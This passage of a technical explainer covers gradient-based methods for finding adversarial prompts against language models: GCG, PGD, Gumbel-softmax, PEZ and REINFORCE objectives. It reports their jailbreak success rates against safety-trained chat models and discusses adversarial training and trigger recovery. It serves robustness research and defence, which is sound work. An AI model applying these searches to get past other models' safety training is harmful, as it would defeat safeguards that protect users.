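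The proxy can fail in both directions, as an invented pair of prompts shows:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the targeted opening | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Chance of naming orange after that opening | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Chance of naming orange after any other opening | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Overall chance of naming orange | 0.034 | 0.508 |

A search that maximises the probability of the opening would choose prompt A by a wide margin, although prompt B is about fifteen times more likely to make the model name the colour. With prompt A, the model usually produces the targeted opening but then declines to name the colour, perhaps with "Sure, the colour is one I'd rather not name". With prompt B, it usually names the colour in a sentence with a different opening.

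*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples of both. In one, a search on Gemma 1.1 7B raised the probability of the targeted opening above 60%, but the model completed the sentence harmlessly. In others, models refused in their first sentences and then provided the unwanted content. An attacker with a perfect search method could therefore maximise the proxy and still fail, and a developer would be wrong to take that failure as evidence of robustness.

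Fixed responses cause a related problem in training. Suppose training makes "orange" less probable after "The colour is". This doesn't determine whether a refusal or "a bright amber" replaces it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that a loss computed only along fixed responses need not determine what the model does after a different opening, such as "Mixing those gives you". Two models can have exactly the same loss even though, after that opening, one always ends up declining and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's predictions at different points in a text can vary independently. Real networks use the same weights for every prediction, so training on one wording does affect others, but the loss doesn't guarantee the right effect.

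A partial remedy is to target several outputs at once. *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (2025) uses the summed probability of a chosen set $\mathcal{K}$ of tokens,

$$-\log \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of token $k$. The sum still has a gradient, but somebody has to write the list. A list for the colour example might include "orange", "amber" and "tangerine". It would penalise harmless talk of orange juice, and it would miss "the colour of a ripe pumpkin".

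### Why sampling blocks the gradient

It would be more direct to have a judge score the model's response and follow the gradient of the score back to the prompt, but the sampling step prevents this. Suppose the model's answer is a single token, "orange" with probability 0.30 and "blue" otherwise, and the judge gives "orange" a score of 1 and "blue" a score of 0. To sample, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "orange" if the number is below 0.30. If it draws 0.45, the answer is "blue". A small change to the prompt's embeddings might raise the probability of "orange" to 0.31, but with the same draw the answer is still "blue" and the score is still 0. The score stays at 0 until the probability passes 0.45, where it jumps to 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

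However, the chance of an unwanted answer rose from 0.30 to 0.31. The expected score is a smooth function of the embeddings, even though the score of any single sample is not. One way to use this smoothness is to replace the sampled tokens with weighted mixtures of tokens, which let a gradient pass through. Geisler and colleagues note that Wichers and colleagues did this in 2024, sending the gradient through both the judge and the model. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, instead leaves the sampled tokens unchanged.

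### Sampling responses and weighting them by score

Let $z$ be the prompt's embeddings and $r(y)$ the judge's score for a response, from 0 for harmless to 1 for unwanted. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla_z \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid z)\, r(y) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid z)\, r(y)\, \nabla_z \log P_\theta(y \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_z \log P_\theta(y \mid z)\big].$$

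The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so a search can estimate it by sampling a few. For each response, the search computes the gradient for making it more probable and multiplies that gradient by the judge's score. Because the score is only a multiplier, the search doesn't need a gradient from the judge, which could even be a person. Geisler and colleagues point out that the fixed-target method is a special case, in which the sampler always returns the same response and the judge always gives it a 1.

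Developers already use this procedure to train models to reason. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the simplest version as sampling answers, marking each right or wrong, and fine-tuning the model on them, with each answer weighted by its mark. A search for adversarial prompts changes the prompt and keeps the model's parameters fixed.

The first problem with estimating the gradient from samples is variance. If the one-token model gives "orange" a probability of 0.01, and the search adjusts that token's log-odds, the true gradient is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. An estimate from one sample is 0 in 99% of cases and 0.99, a hundred times too large, in the other 1%. The estimates are correct on average, but four samples will contain no "orange" about 96% of the time, and the search then has no gradient to follow. Safety training makes unwanted responses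 rare, so this problem is worst on the models that developers most need to test.

A common way to reduce the variance is to compare each response with the others. For $K$ samples, the leave-one-out estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[r(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r(y_j)\Big] \nabla_z \log P_\theta(y_i \mid z).$$

If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their weights in the sum are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, so the search moves towards the response that named the colour and away from the three that didn't. The subtraction leaves the average of the estimate unchanged, but when all the scores are equal, every weight is zero and so is the estimate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes the same problem in training models on questions with right and wrong answers, where more than half of the prompts can give no gradient even with 32 samples each. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant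 to the subtracted average, so that when every response is harmless the search still moves away from all of them.

They also used at most four responses per step and chose some of them deliberately, which makes the estimate biased but more useful. Adding only one random response to the fixed target did not help on Llama 3 8B. The success rate went from 35% to 36% when the judge read 512 tokens of each response, and from 29% to 22% when it read 128.

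The second drawback is the extra computation. A fixed target is about 20 tokens long, while Geisler and colleagues generated responses of up to 128 tokens and had to evaluate candidate prompts on several of them. Each step therefore takes much longer, but their search still outperformed the fixed-target version at most of the running times they compared on Llama 3 8B.

With the full method, the success rate of a GCG search on that model rose from 35% to 73%. On a version of the model with an added defence, it rose from 2% to 23%, so much of that defence's apparent robustness had come from the choice of target. When Geisler and colleagues proposed token swaps at random and used the new objective only to choose among them, the search still beat the standard one by a large margin. Testing candidates therefore mattered more than the sampled gradient, as it had in the experiments on predicted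 and actual changes.

The third drawback is dependence on the judge, which in these experiments was another language model answering "yes" or "no". The expected score equals the probability of an unwanted response only if the judge's scores are accurate probabilities. A search that maximises the score will also find responses that the judge scores wrongly. In the colour example, a judge that checks for the word "orange" would give a high score to a recipe for orange juice and a score of zero to #FFA500, the web colour code for orange. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that early evaluations of language models relied on simple string matching of this kind.

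Language models make better judges than word lists, but in the GCG experiments the same judge guided the search and scored the final results, so some of the gain could have come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues looked through random examples and saw no systematic problem. Their PGD experiments are a better check because the judge that guided the search was smaller than, and different from, the one that scored the results. The success rate still rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 56% to 82% on Gemma 1.1 2B, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. However, both judges came from the same benchmark and may share some errors.

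## Can tokens be made continuous, optimised and turned back into text?

Yes, but converting the result back into text often loses much of what the optimisation gained. A search can give each position a set of weights over the whole vocabulary instead of a single token, adjust those weights using the gradient as if they were pixel values, and then keep one token at each position. This is called a relaxation because it loosens the requirement that each position hold exactly one token.

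### Mixing tokens

A one-hot vector puts all the weight on one token, but a relaxation permits any weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens it is a triangle, with the real tokens at the corners and their mixtures everywhere else. The search runs at all positions of the prompt at once:

1. Give each position a vector $p$ with one weight for every token in the vocabulary.
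2. Feed the model the weighted mean of the embeddings, $e(p) = \sum_j p_j e_j$, in place of a single token's embedding.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and take a small step that lowers the loss.
4. Return the weights to the simplex, because the step may have made some negative or changed their sum.
5. Repeat, then round by keeping the token with the largest weight at each position.

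At a corner of the simplex, the weighted mean is the embedding of a real token and the model works as usual. At other points, the model receives vectors that did not occur in training, but it can still compute an output and a gradient.

The derivative of the loss with respect to token $j$'s weight $p_j$ is $g \cdot e_j$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the input embedding and $e_j$ is the token's embedding. The first-order estimate for token swaps ranks candidates by the same product, so a relaxation that starts from real text has no better information at its first step. Its advantage is that it can take a small step and compute a new gradient, as in image optimisation.

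### The rounding gap

Take again the three tokens with one-dimensional embeddings, A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 2, and the loss $1 - z + z^2$. A mixture has $z = 0.5\,p_B + 2\,p_C$. Suppose the search starts at A with a step size of 0.1. The slope at A is −1, so the first step adds 0.05 to the weight of B and 0.2 to that of C, which makes the weights 1, 0.05 and 0.2. To return to the nearest point of the simplex, the search subtracts the same amount $\psi$ from every weight and sets any negative result to zero:

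$$p_i = \max(s_i - \psi,\, 0), \quad \text{with } \psi \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

Here $s_i$ are the weights after the step and $\psi$ is 0.1, so A has weight 0.9, B has 0 and C has 0.1. Every later step follows the same pattern.

| Steps taken | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | $z$ | Loss of the mixture | Loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
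| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Many | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The mixture reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.75, but rounding it returns token A, the starting point, which has a loss of 1. Token B alone would also have reached 0.75, but it never receives any weight. C is four times as far from A as B is, so each step adds four times as much weight to C, and the projection then removes B's smaller share.

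The rounding gap is the loss of the final text minus the loss of the final mixture, here 0.25. Changing the starting point may not close it. From equal weights on all three tokens, small steps lead to about 46% A, 38% B and 15% C, which also gives $z = 0.5$ and rounds to A. Every mixture with $z = 0.5$ has the same loss, so the gradient does not steer the search towards pure B rather than a blend. Rando and colleagues measured the same kind of rounding gap, a fall in success when they restored Chameleon's real image tokens.

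### Sampling from the mixture

One remedy is to change what the search minimises. The plain relaxation uses the loss of the average embedding, but the average loss of the real tokens would be a better objective. If a computer drew one token according to the weights, the expected loss in the example would be

$$1 \times p_A + 0.75 \times p_B + 3 \times p_C.$$

For 75% A and 25% C, this is 1.5, twice the loss of the blended vector. It falls to 0.75 only when all the weight is on B, so the rounding gap disappears at the minimum. However, drawing a token blocks the gradient, just as sampling a response does.

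Guo and colleagues got around this with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth imitation of a random draw. Each token $j$ has an adjustable score $\Theta_j$. The search adds random noise $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and computes

$$\tilde{p}_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}.$$

Picking the token with the highest noisy score would be an exact random draw from the softmax of the original scores. The formula instead gives every token a weight, and lowering the temperature $T$ shifts more of the weight to the token with the highest noisy score. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 52% of the weight at $T = 10$, 73% at $T = 1$ and 99.995% at $T = 0.1$.

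At a low temperature the samples are close to real tokens, but a small change to the scores barely changes most of them. Most samples therefore give very little gradient, and an occasional one gives a very large gradient. A higher temperature gives a steadier gradient, but the samples are then blends of tokens that no user could type.

The method can include any other smooth term in the objective. Guo and colleagues added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable and another for straying from the original meaning, and minimised

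$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\big[\ell(\tilde{p})\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{(improbability)} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\text{(change in meaning)},$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties. This is the relaxation that cut a news classifier's accuracy to 2.5%, and it also lowered that of a GPT-2 classifier on film reviews from 93.8% to 7.6%.

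The optimised scores define a distribution, so Guo and colleagues drew several texts from it and stopped when one fooled the classifier. In the example with 46% A, 38% B and 15% C, five draws would include B about 91% of the time, whereas rounding to the largest weight would always pick A. Sampling is less effective for longer texts. If each of 20 positions had 90% of its weight on the right token, a single draw would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time.

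The Gumbel-softmax already had a reputation for being quick but less thorough. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used it to train a network that proposes word changes for many texts, and compared this with a greedy search that tests replacements one at a time. To change five words in a 300-word review, with 500 candidate replacements for each, the greedy search runs the classifier about 2,800 times. It had the highest success rate of the methods compared, while the Gumbel version had a medium success rate but needed far fewer runs.

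The method did much worse on chat models with safety training than on classifiers. To fool a classifier, the search only has to cause one wrong choice among a few labels, but against a chat model it usually has to make every token of a target response likely.

### Limiting how mixed a position can be

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues tried to make relaxation work on chat models in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024), before their work on REINFORCE. They pointed out that the Gumbel-softmax does not concentrate the underlying distribution, even when its samples look concentrated. Their search drops the random noise and applies PGD directly to the weights, with the simplex projection above. That projection sets small weights to exactly zero, so each position soon mixes only a few tokens. On one example prompt, the number of tokens with nonzero weight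 fell from about 65,000 to around 10 per position.

They also limited the entropy of each position, a measure of how evenly its weight is spread. The version they used is the Gini index, and the limit has the form

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le S.$$

The index is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/n$ for an equal mixture of $n$ tokens. When a position is too mixed, the search moves its weights away from the equal mixture until they meet the limit, then repeats the simplex projection if needed. One correction may not bring the weights within the limit, but the search applies it at every step.

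In the three-token example, 75% A and 25% C has an index of 0.375. A limit of 0.18 changes the weights to 90% and 10%, which raises the mixture's loss to 0.84. The mixture still rounds to A, so the gap between their losses shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16 only because the mixture's loss has risen. An entropy limit brings the relaxed loss closer to the loss of real text, but it cannot by itself bring a better token into the mixture.

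As another safeguard, the search rounds the weights after every step, runs the model on the resulting text and keeps the best text so far. If it finds no better text for a while, it starts again from the best one. The output is therefore always real text with a known loss, but each step requires an extra run of the model.

Geisler and colleagues reported that this PGD matched the results of GCG, the leading discrete search, at up to ten times the speed. On the chat model Vicuna 7B, after 60 seconds per prompt, the success rates were 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for the Gumbel-softmax method. These rates come from matching patterns in the responses, which is a lenient test. They call the Gumbel-softmax method "virtually unable" to fool such models. That description fits the very low probabilities the method achieved for the target responses, but not its 40% success rate.

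The speed also depends on how many prompts a developer has to optimise. PGD handled 25 prompts in parallel, and the reported time is the average per prompt, whereas GCG uses the same kind of parallel capacity to test many changes to one prompt. PGD took about 94 times as many steps per second as GCG but was at most ten times as fast overall, so each step achieved much less. One reason is that a PGD step can change the mixture without changing the text, as every step did in the three-token example. In their later comparison, Geisler and colleagues also note that a PGD step moves the weights at every position but may leave the rounded prompt unchanged, while a GCG step always changes one token.

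The entropy limit contributed little. The average cross-entropy of the target response was 0.092 with the basic relaxation, 0.085 when the search could also vary the prompt's length, and 0.078 with the entropy limit added. The standard errors were about 0.01, as large as either improvement. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over the Gumbel-softmax to the choice of relaxation.

### Rounding to the nearest embedding

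The searches so far adjust weights over the vocabulary. A search can also adjust the embeddings directly, then round each to the nearest token's embedding. This works in the three-token example because the best point, $z = 0.5$, is exactly where B lies, but with thousands of dimensions the best point is rarely so close to a token.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) introduced a method named PEZ, which rounds before computing each gradient as well as at the end. It keeps a continuous copy $P$ of the prompt's embeddings and repeats three operations:

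$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad g = \nabla_{P'} L(P'), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma g.$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_E$ replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the model's table, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The model only processes real tokens, so it computes every loss on real text. This rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change to $P$ usually leaves the nearest token the same. PEZ therefore uses a straight-through gradient, which it computes at $P'$ and applies to $P$ as though there had been no rounding.

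Suppose PEZ starts at A in the example, with $\gamma = 0.1$. The slope at A is −1, so the continuous copy moves to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. The copy is nearest to A until it passes 0.25, the halfway point between A and B. The search then rounds to B, where the slope is zero, and stops at the right answer. So small gradients can add up over several steps until they change a token.

With $\gamma = 2$, the copy jumps from 0 to 2 and the nearest token becomes C. The slope there is 3, which sends the copy to −4. It then rounds to A, climbs back to 0 in two steps, jumps to C again and repeats this cycle without ever rounding to B. PEZ has no rounding gap, but its straight-through gradient is computed at the nearest token and applied to the continuous copy, so nothing guarantees that a step improves the text. On real models PEZ also swings between good and bad prompts, and its result depends on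 keeping the best one found.

Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, rounded only at the end, but tried to keep the embeddings in the region where real tokens lie. They added a penalty on the distance of each embedding $e_i$ from $\bar{e}$, the average of all the embeddings in the table:

$$L(e_1, \dots, e_m) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert e_i - \bar{e} \rVert^2.$$

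On Llama 2 7B Chat the average embedding is close to zero, so weight decay, which shrinks every value slightly at each step, has nearly the same effect as the penalty. The penalty stops the search from moving to embeddings far from any token, but the average of 32,000 points in 4,096 dimensions may have no token close to it, so the final rounding to tokens can still change the model's response.

Jacob Chacko and colleagues reported that their method succeeded at least as often as GCG on five open chat models and ran about 100 times faster. They also tested PGD, which did worse than GCG on all five models under the stricter of their two scoring rules. This conflicts with the finding that PGD matched GCG, although the models, settings and scoring differed. In both papers, the new method did better than the older ones.

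### Relaxations and discrete search on harmless tasks

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, warn that such reports are hard to compare because each new search method uses its own models, settings and objective. Harmless tasks with a known answer are a cleaner test of these methods.

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) generated pictures from 100 known prompts and tested how well several methods could recover the wording. The searches maximised a score from CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches a picture. GCG scored slightly higher than PEZ, but PEZ's prompts were closer to the original wording and produced pictures more like the originals. For a picture of a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss, PEZ's prompt included "goofy", "smiling" and "orc" among a lot of gibberish.

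GCG got close to its best result within 25 steps and then hardly improved, while PEZ improved slowly and overtook it on these similarity measures. Both searches ran for the same number of steps, but PEZ used much less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, while GCG also tests 512 candidates. GCG optimised the score itself slightly better, but the score was an imperfect measure of the real goal. An ordinary captioning model, which ran no search, recovered the wording better than PEZ did.

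Skapars and colleagues got the strongest result for relaxation when they used it to recover text prompts. They compared it with other methods on 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens, using TinyStories-33M and giving the discrete searches a similar maximum running time. ARCA, in the table, is a discrete search that changes tokens from left to right.

| Method | Prompts recovered exactly, given all next-token probabilities | Prompts recovered exactly, given only 25 output tokens |
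|---|---|---|
| Skapars and colleagues' relaxation | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The relaxation alone explains little of the 79.5%. When Skapars and colleagues removed their other changes to the optimiser, the method recovered 23.4% of prompts, about the same as a search that adjusts embeddings directly (24.6%). The most important change was multiplying every token's score by 0.9 at each step. Without it, the full method recovered only 20.0%. They also cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients every 50 steps and restarted from random scores every 1,500 steps.

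These changes probably help because of the low temperature, 0.05. A token whose score is 0.5 above a rival's gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so the mixture stays close to real text and rounding loses little. The risk is that the search gets stuck on a wrong token. Shrinking the scores reduces this risk because an early choice fades unless new gradients keep supporting it.

The relaxation's large lead over GCG also depends on having the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens, since usually only the original prompt matches them all. Given only the output text, the relaxation was about twice as successful as GCG rather than nearly seven times, and neither recovered many prompts. Discrete search did better at finding trigger phrases planted in a model. Skapars and colleagues note that GCG beat both PEZ and the Gumbel-softmax method on this task in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*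 (2024).

The best evidence on finding text that activates a chosen feature comes from Cardoso and colleagues, who tested four discrete searches on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their own method, which builds starting prompts from the model's likely next tokens and then makes GCG-style swaps, produced a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features. They did not test a relaxation, so their results do not help decide between relaxation and discrete search.

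The fairest general comparison is in *Claudini* (2026), which gave 33 published methods, including relaxations and discrete searches, the same amount of computation to make models output random tokens. *Claudini* reports that the strongest method was a discrete search descended from GCG. Random targets are harmless and have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the test measures only how well each method searches.

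Discrete search therefore works better when the aim is to make a model produce a particular response, which is also the usual aim of the inner search in adversarial training. Relaxation can work much better when the feedback is detailed enough to identify a single prompt. It is also still a good option when a developer needs many prompts at once and can accept that some will fail after rounding.

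## How does search over real tokens use the gradient, and what does it cost?

Searches over real tokens use the gradient to suggest token replacements, then run the model to see which ones work. Every prompt they test is already made of real tokens, so no effectiveness is lost in rounding, but they need a very large number of model runs. The main methods differ in how many replacements they test before accepting one.

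### From one candidate to hundreds

HotFlip relies on the gradient alone. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built it to fool a classifier that sorts news articles by topic and reads them one character at a time. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ subtracts 1 from the one-hot vector at $a$ and adds 1 at $b$, so the predicted change in the classifier's loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}.$$

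One forward and one backward pass give this value for every character at every position, and the search picks the change with the largest value. To combine several changes, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each step and computes a new gradient for each. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier relabel an article about Soweto from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the search made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

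*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added a test of the gradient's suggestions. The task was a harmless one, getting a model to fill in a blank after a film review with a word that matched the reviewer's opinion. Between the review and the blank were a few adjustable tokens. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one of these positions, uses the gradient to shortlist the 10 or 100 tokens with the best predicted effect, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. With the resulting prompt, the model RoBERTa judged 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand.

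AutoPrompt commits to a position before testing whether any swap there helps. GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, removes this restriction by testing swaps at many positions in the same step:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every position's one-hot vector.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
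3. Create a batch of candidate prompts, 512 by default. Each differs from the current prompt in one token, at a random position, with a random replacement from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on each candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and repeat.

This seemingly minor change from AutoPrompt greatly improves the results at the same computational complexity, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*.

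In the three-token example, a search that used only the gradient would move from A to C and make the loss worse, while one that tested both B and C would choose B. The gradient therefore only needs to get a good token onto the shortlist, because the search uses forward passes to choose among the candidates.

According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), AutoPrompt and GCG use large batches to compensate for inaccurate gradient predictions. GlitchMiner searches for glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically. It avoids large batches by considering only a small local region of the vocabulary, where the predictions are more accurate.

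### Recovering a hidden prompt

Skapars and colleagues' prompt-recovery task is a harmless example of GCG in use. The loss measures how far the next-token probabilities for a candidate prompt are from those for the hidden prompt, and is zero when the two prompts match.

A ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,257 has about 500,000 possible single-token swaps. Skapars and colleagues shortlisted 128 tokens per position, which reduces these to 1,280 swaps, and tested 700 random draws from them at each step. Over 700 steps, that comes to 490,000 forward passes to test candidates and another 700 to compute the gradients.

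GCG recovered slightly fewer whole prompts than PEZ, but it put the right token in the right position 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for PEZ. This suggests that GCG often finds part of a prompt and then gets stuck. Skapars and colleagues' version accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss, so it cannot make progress when two tokens have to change together.

### The cost of one search

GCG usually tests 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, which takes 256,000 forward passes for one prompt. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, timed the search on Llama 2 7B Chat. Each step took 9.2 seconds on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so 500 steps take about 77 minutes.

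Some searches run longer; Williams and colleagues ran GCG for 3,000 steps to recover image prompts. A developer could save time by stopping early, but when a search fails, that would make it harder to tell whether the model was robust or the search was poor.

The search time is tolerable for a single test of a model. Searches for 100 prompts would take a little over five days on one GPU, but a developer can divide them among many GPUs and only has to run them once for each model. Adversarial training needs a new search for every prompt in every batch, because each update changes the weights and therefore which prompts work. Even a small training run of 1,000 updates with 32 prompts each would require 32,000 searches, or about 4.7 years on the same GPU. When an image classifier is trained this way, each search needs only about ten forward and backward passes per picture.

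Methods that train on GCG's prompts, such as R2D2, therefore have to use less computation for the search. HotFlip's results show that this is risky. To create training examples quickly, Ebrahimi and colleagues used one gradient to change 20% of an article's characters at once. They then tested the trained classifiers with the full search, which recomputes the gradient after each change.

| Training examples | Success rate of the full search |
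|---|---|
| Ordinary articles only | 98.2% |
| Added random character changes | 95.6% |
| Added perturbed embeddings | 87.4% |
| Added HotFlip changes | 69.3% |

Training on HotFlip changes helped most, and it reduced the error rate on unaltered articles from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on random changes helped little, as with random noise in image classifiers. The full search still fooled the best of these classifiers on more than two thirds of articles, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute mainly to the weaker search used in training. Because the test used character changes, it favoured the classifier trained on them over the one trained on perturbed embeddings.

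### Attempts to make it faster

Most of GCG's running time goes into the forward passes on candidates. Zhao and colleagues reduced their number with probe sampling, which uses a much smaller model, GPT-2, to screen the candidates. At each step the small model computes a loss for all 512, while the large model computes one for a small random sample. The method then measures how similarly the two models rank that sample, with a score $\alpha$ from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement. The large model goes on to test only the small model's best

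$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,B}{R}$$

candidates, where $B$ is the batch size and $R$ is a setting that controls how strict the screening is. With $B = 512$, $R = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, that leaves 32. When the models agree more, the search relies more on the small model and keeps fewer candidates.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, probe sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, a speed-up of 3.5 times. The paper's headline figure of 5.6 times also includes simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt to escape a dead end. Simulated annealing alone was 3.4 times as fast as ordinary GCG. On Vicuna 7B, probe sampling alone gave a speed-up of only 2.1 times.

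The faster search raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added randomness may have helped it avoid dead ends. Their test counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so both rates may be too high. The success rate also depended on the small model used for screening, falling to 57% with Flan-T5.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) removed the backward pass instead, in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from a hidden layer's activations, which the forward pass already produces. The paper reports a 532% increase in successful searches per second for single-step changes to embeddings. But for GCG, the method processed prompts 1.5 to 3 times as fast, with about the same success rate as the exact gradient.

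Even that gain would probably disappear at GCG's usual settings, where each step has one backward pass and more than 500 forward passes, so removing the backward pass would save less than 1% of the work. Ciosek and colleagues' ordinary GCG searches took only about 5 to 10 seconds per prompt, roughly as long as a single step in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so they must have used much less computation.

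Gradient prediction is also poorly suited to adversarial training, which changes the model after every batch. Each formula applies to one model, layer, objective and type of prompt, and Ciosek and colleagues warn that changes to the model may require fitting it again. In one of their embedding experiments, fitting took between 160 and 260 seconds and saved time overall only after at least 1,280 prompts.

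These speed-ups make testing much more practical, but a full GCG search is still too slow to run inside a training loop. At 5.6 times the speed, a search still takes about 14 minutes per prompt, and the small training run above would take about ten months.

### How much does the gradient contribute?

Since the search uses forward passes to make the final choice, it might do nearly as well with candidate swaps picked at random. Measurements by Cardoso and colleagues on Gemma and by Chan and colleagues on GPT-2 already suggested this, because the gradient's ranking was a poor guide to which individual swaps would help.

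Ciosek and colleagues' experiment tests whether GCG needs an exact gradient, because their two versions of GCG differ only in where the suggestions come from. On Qwen2.5-3B, the search succeeded on 49.4% of test requests with the exact gradient and 50.9% with the predicted one. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. These differences are within the margin of error, so GCG does not seem to need an exact gradient.

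Strings of random tokens succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama 2 7B. Each string was a single guess, whereas GCG tests many candidates and keeps the best, so the comparison shows the value of searching but not whether the gradient is essential. A test of the gradient would have to keep the forward passes and randomise only the shortlist.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge suggests that search can succeed without a gradient. The organisers trained a model to produce 100 fixed texts in response to secret trigger phrases, and entrants had to find prompts that produced those texts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* reports that simple evolutionary algorithms, which alter prompts at random and keep the ones that score best, did this nearly every time. On a scale where 1 means the model always produces the right text, a public implementation of GCG scored only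 0.07, while the winning team's version scored 0.99. So the details of an implementation can matter more than whether it uses a gradient. However, gradients may be more useful against safety training, which makes unwanted responses harder to obtain, whereas this model's training had made the target texts easier to obtain.

A language model can also write the prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with GCG in *Prompts have evil twins*. They sampled 100 responses from Vicuna 7B to each of 100 ordinary prompts, then looked for a different prompt that would make the same responses as likely as possible. GPT-4 guessed the original prompt from the responses, while GCG searched for a new one. They compared each new prompt with the original by KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts give exactly the same distribution of responses.

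Starting from arbitrary tokens, GCG beat GPT-4's guess on only 54% of the prompts, despite using far more runs of the model. When it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on that guess 92% of the time. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4's guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. GCG turned this into "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which lowered the divergence to 3.7. The better starting point helped a great deal, but Melamed and colleagues did not try random swaps from it, so the gradient's share of the improvement is unknown.

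The gradient probably reduces the number of candidates these searches need to test, but they can work without it. Geisler and colleagues found that random swaps with a better objective beat standard GCG, which supports this view. A better gradient estimate would therefore not remove the main computational burden in adversarial training, which is testing candidates.

### Why the results are usually gibberish

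GCG's usual loss doesn't reward readable text, and most token sequences are unreadable, so the search usually produces gibberish. AutoPrompt's best prompt for film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which worked better than a sensible sentence.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined prompts that GCG found for 17 open models and for a small model whose tokens were whole words. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search on the small model returned a list beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". Removing the final full stop from this list changed the model's output far more than removing any other token, and the same was true of the original sentence. In general, a few tokens, mostly nouns and punctuation, had most of the effect. For the two models whose training text was available, the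 found prompts also used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts.

Other models can still respond to the meaning of this text. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 judged that Google's Gemini Pro faithfully answered 75 of the 100 prompts found on Vicuna, and that GPT-4 itself faithfully answered 62. The surviving words, such as "aerate soil" in the example above, may explain much of this.

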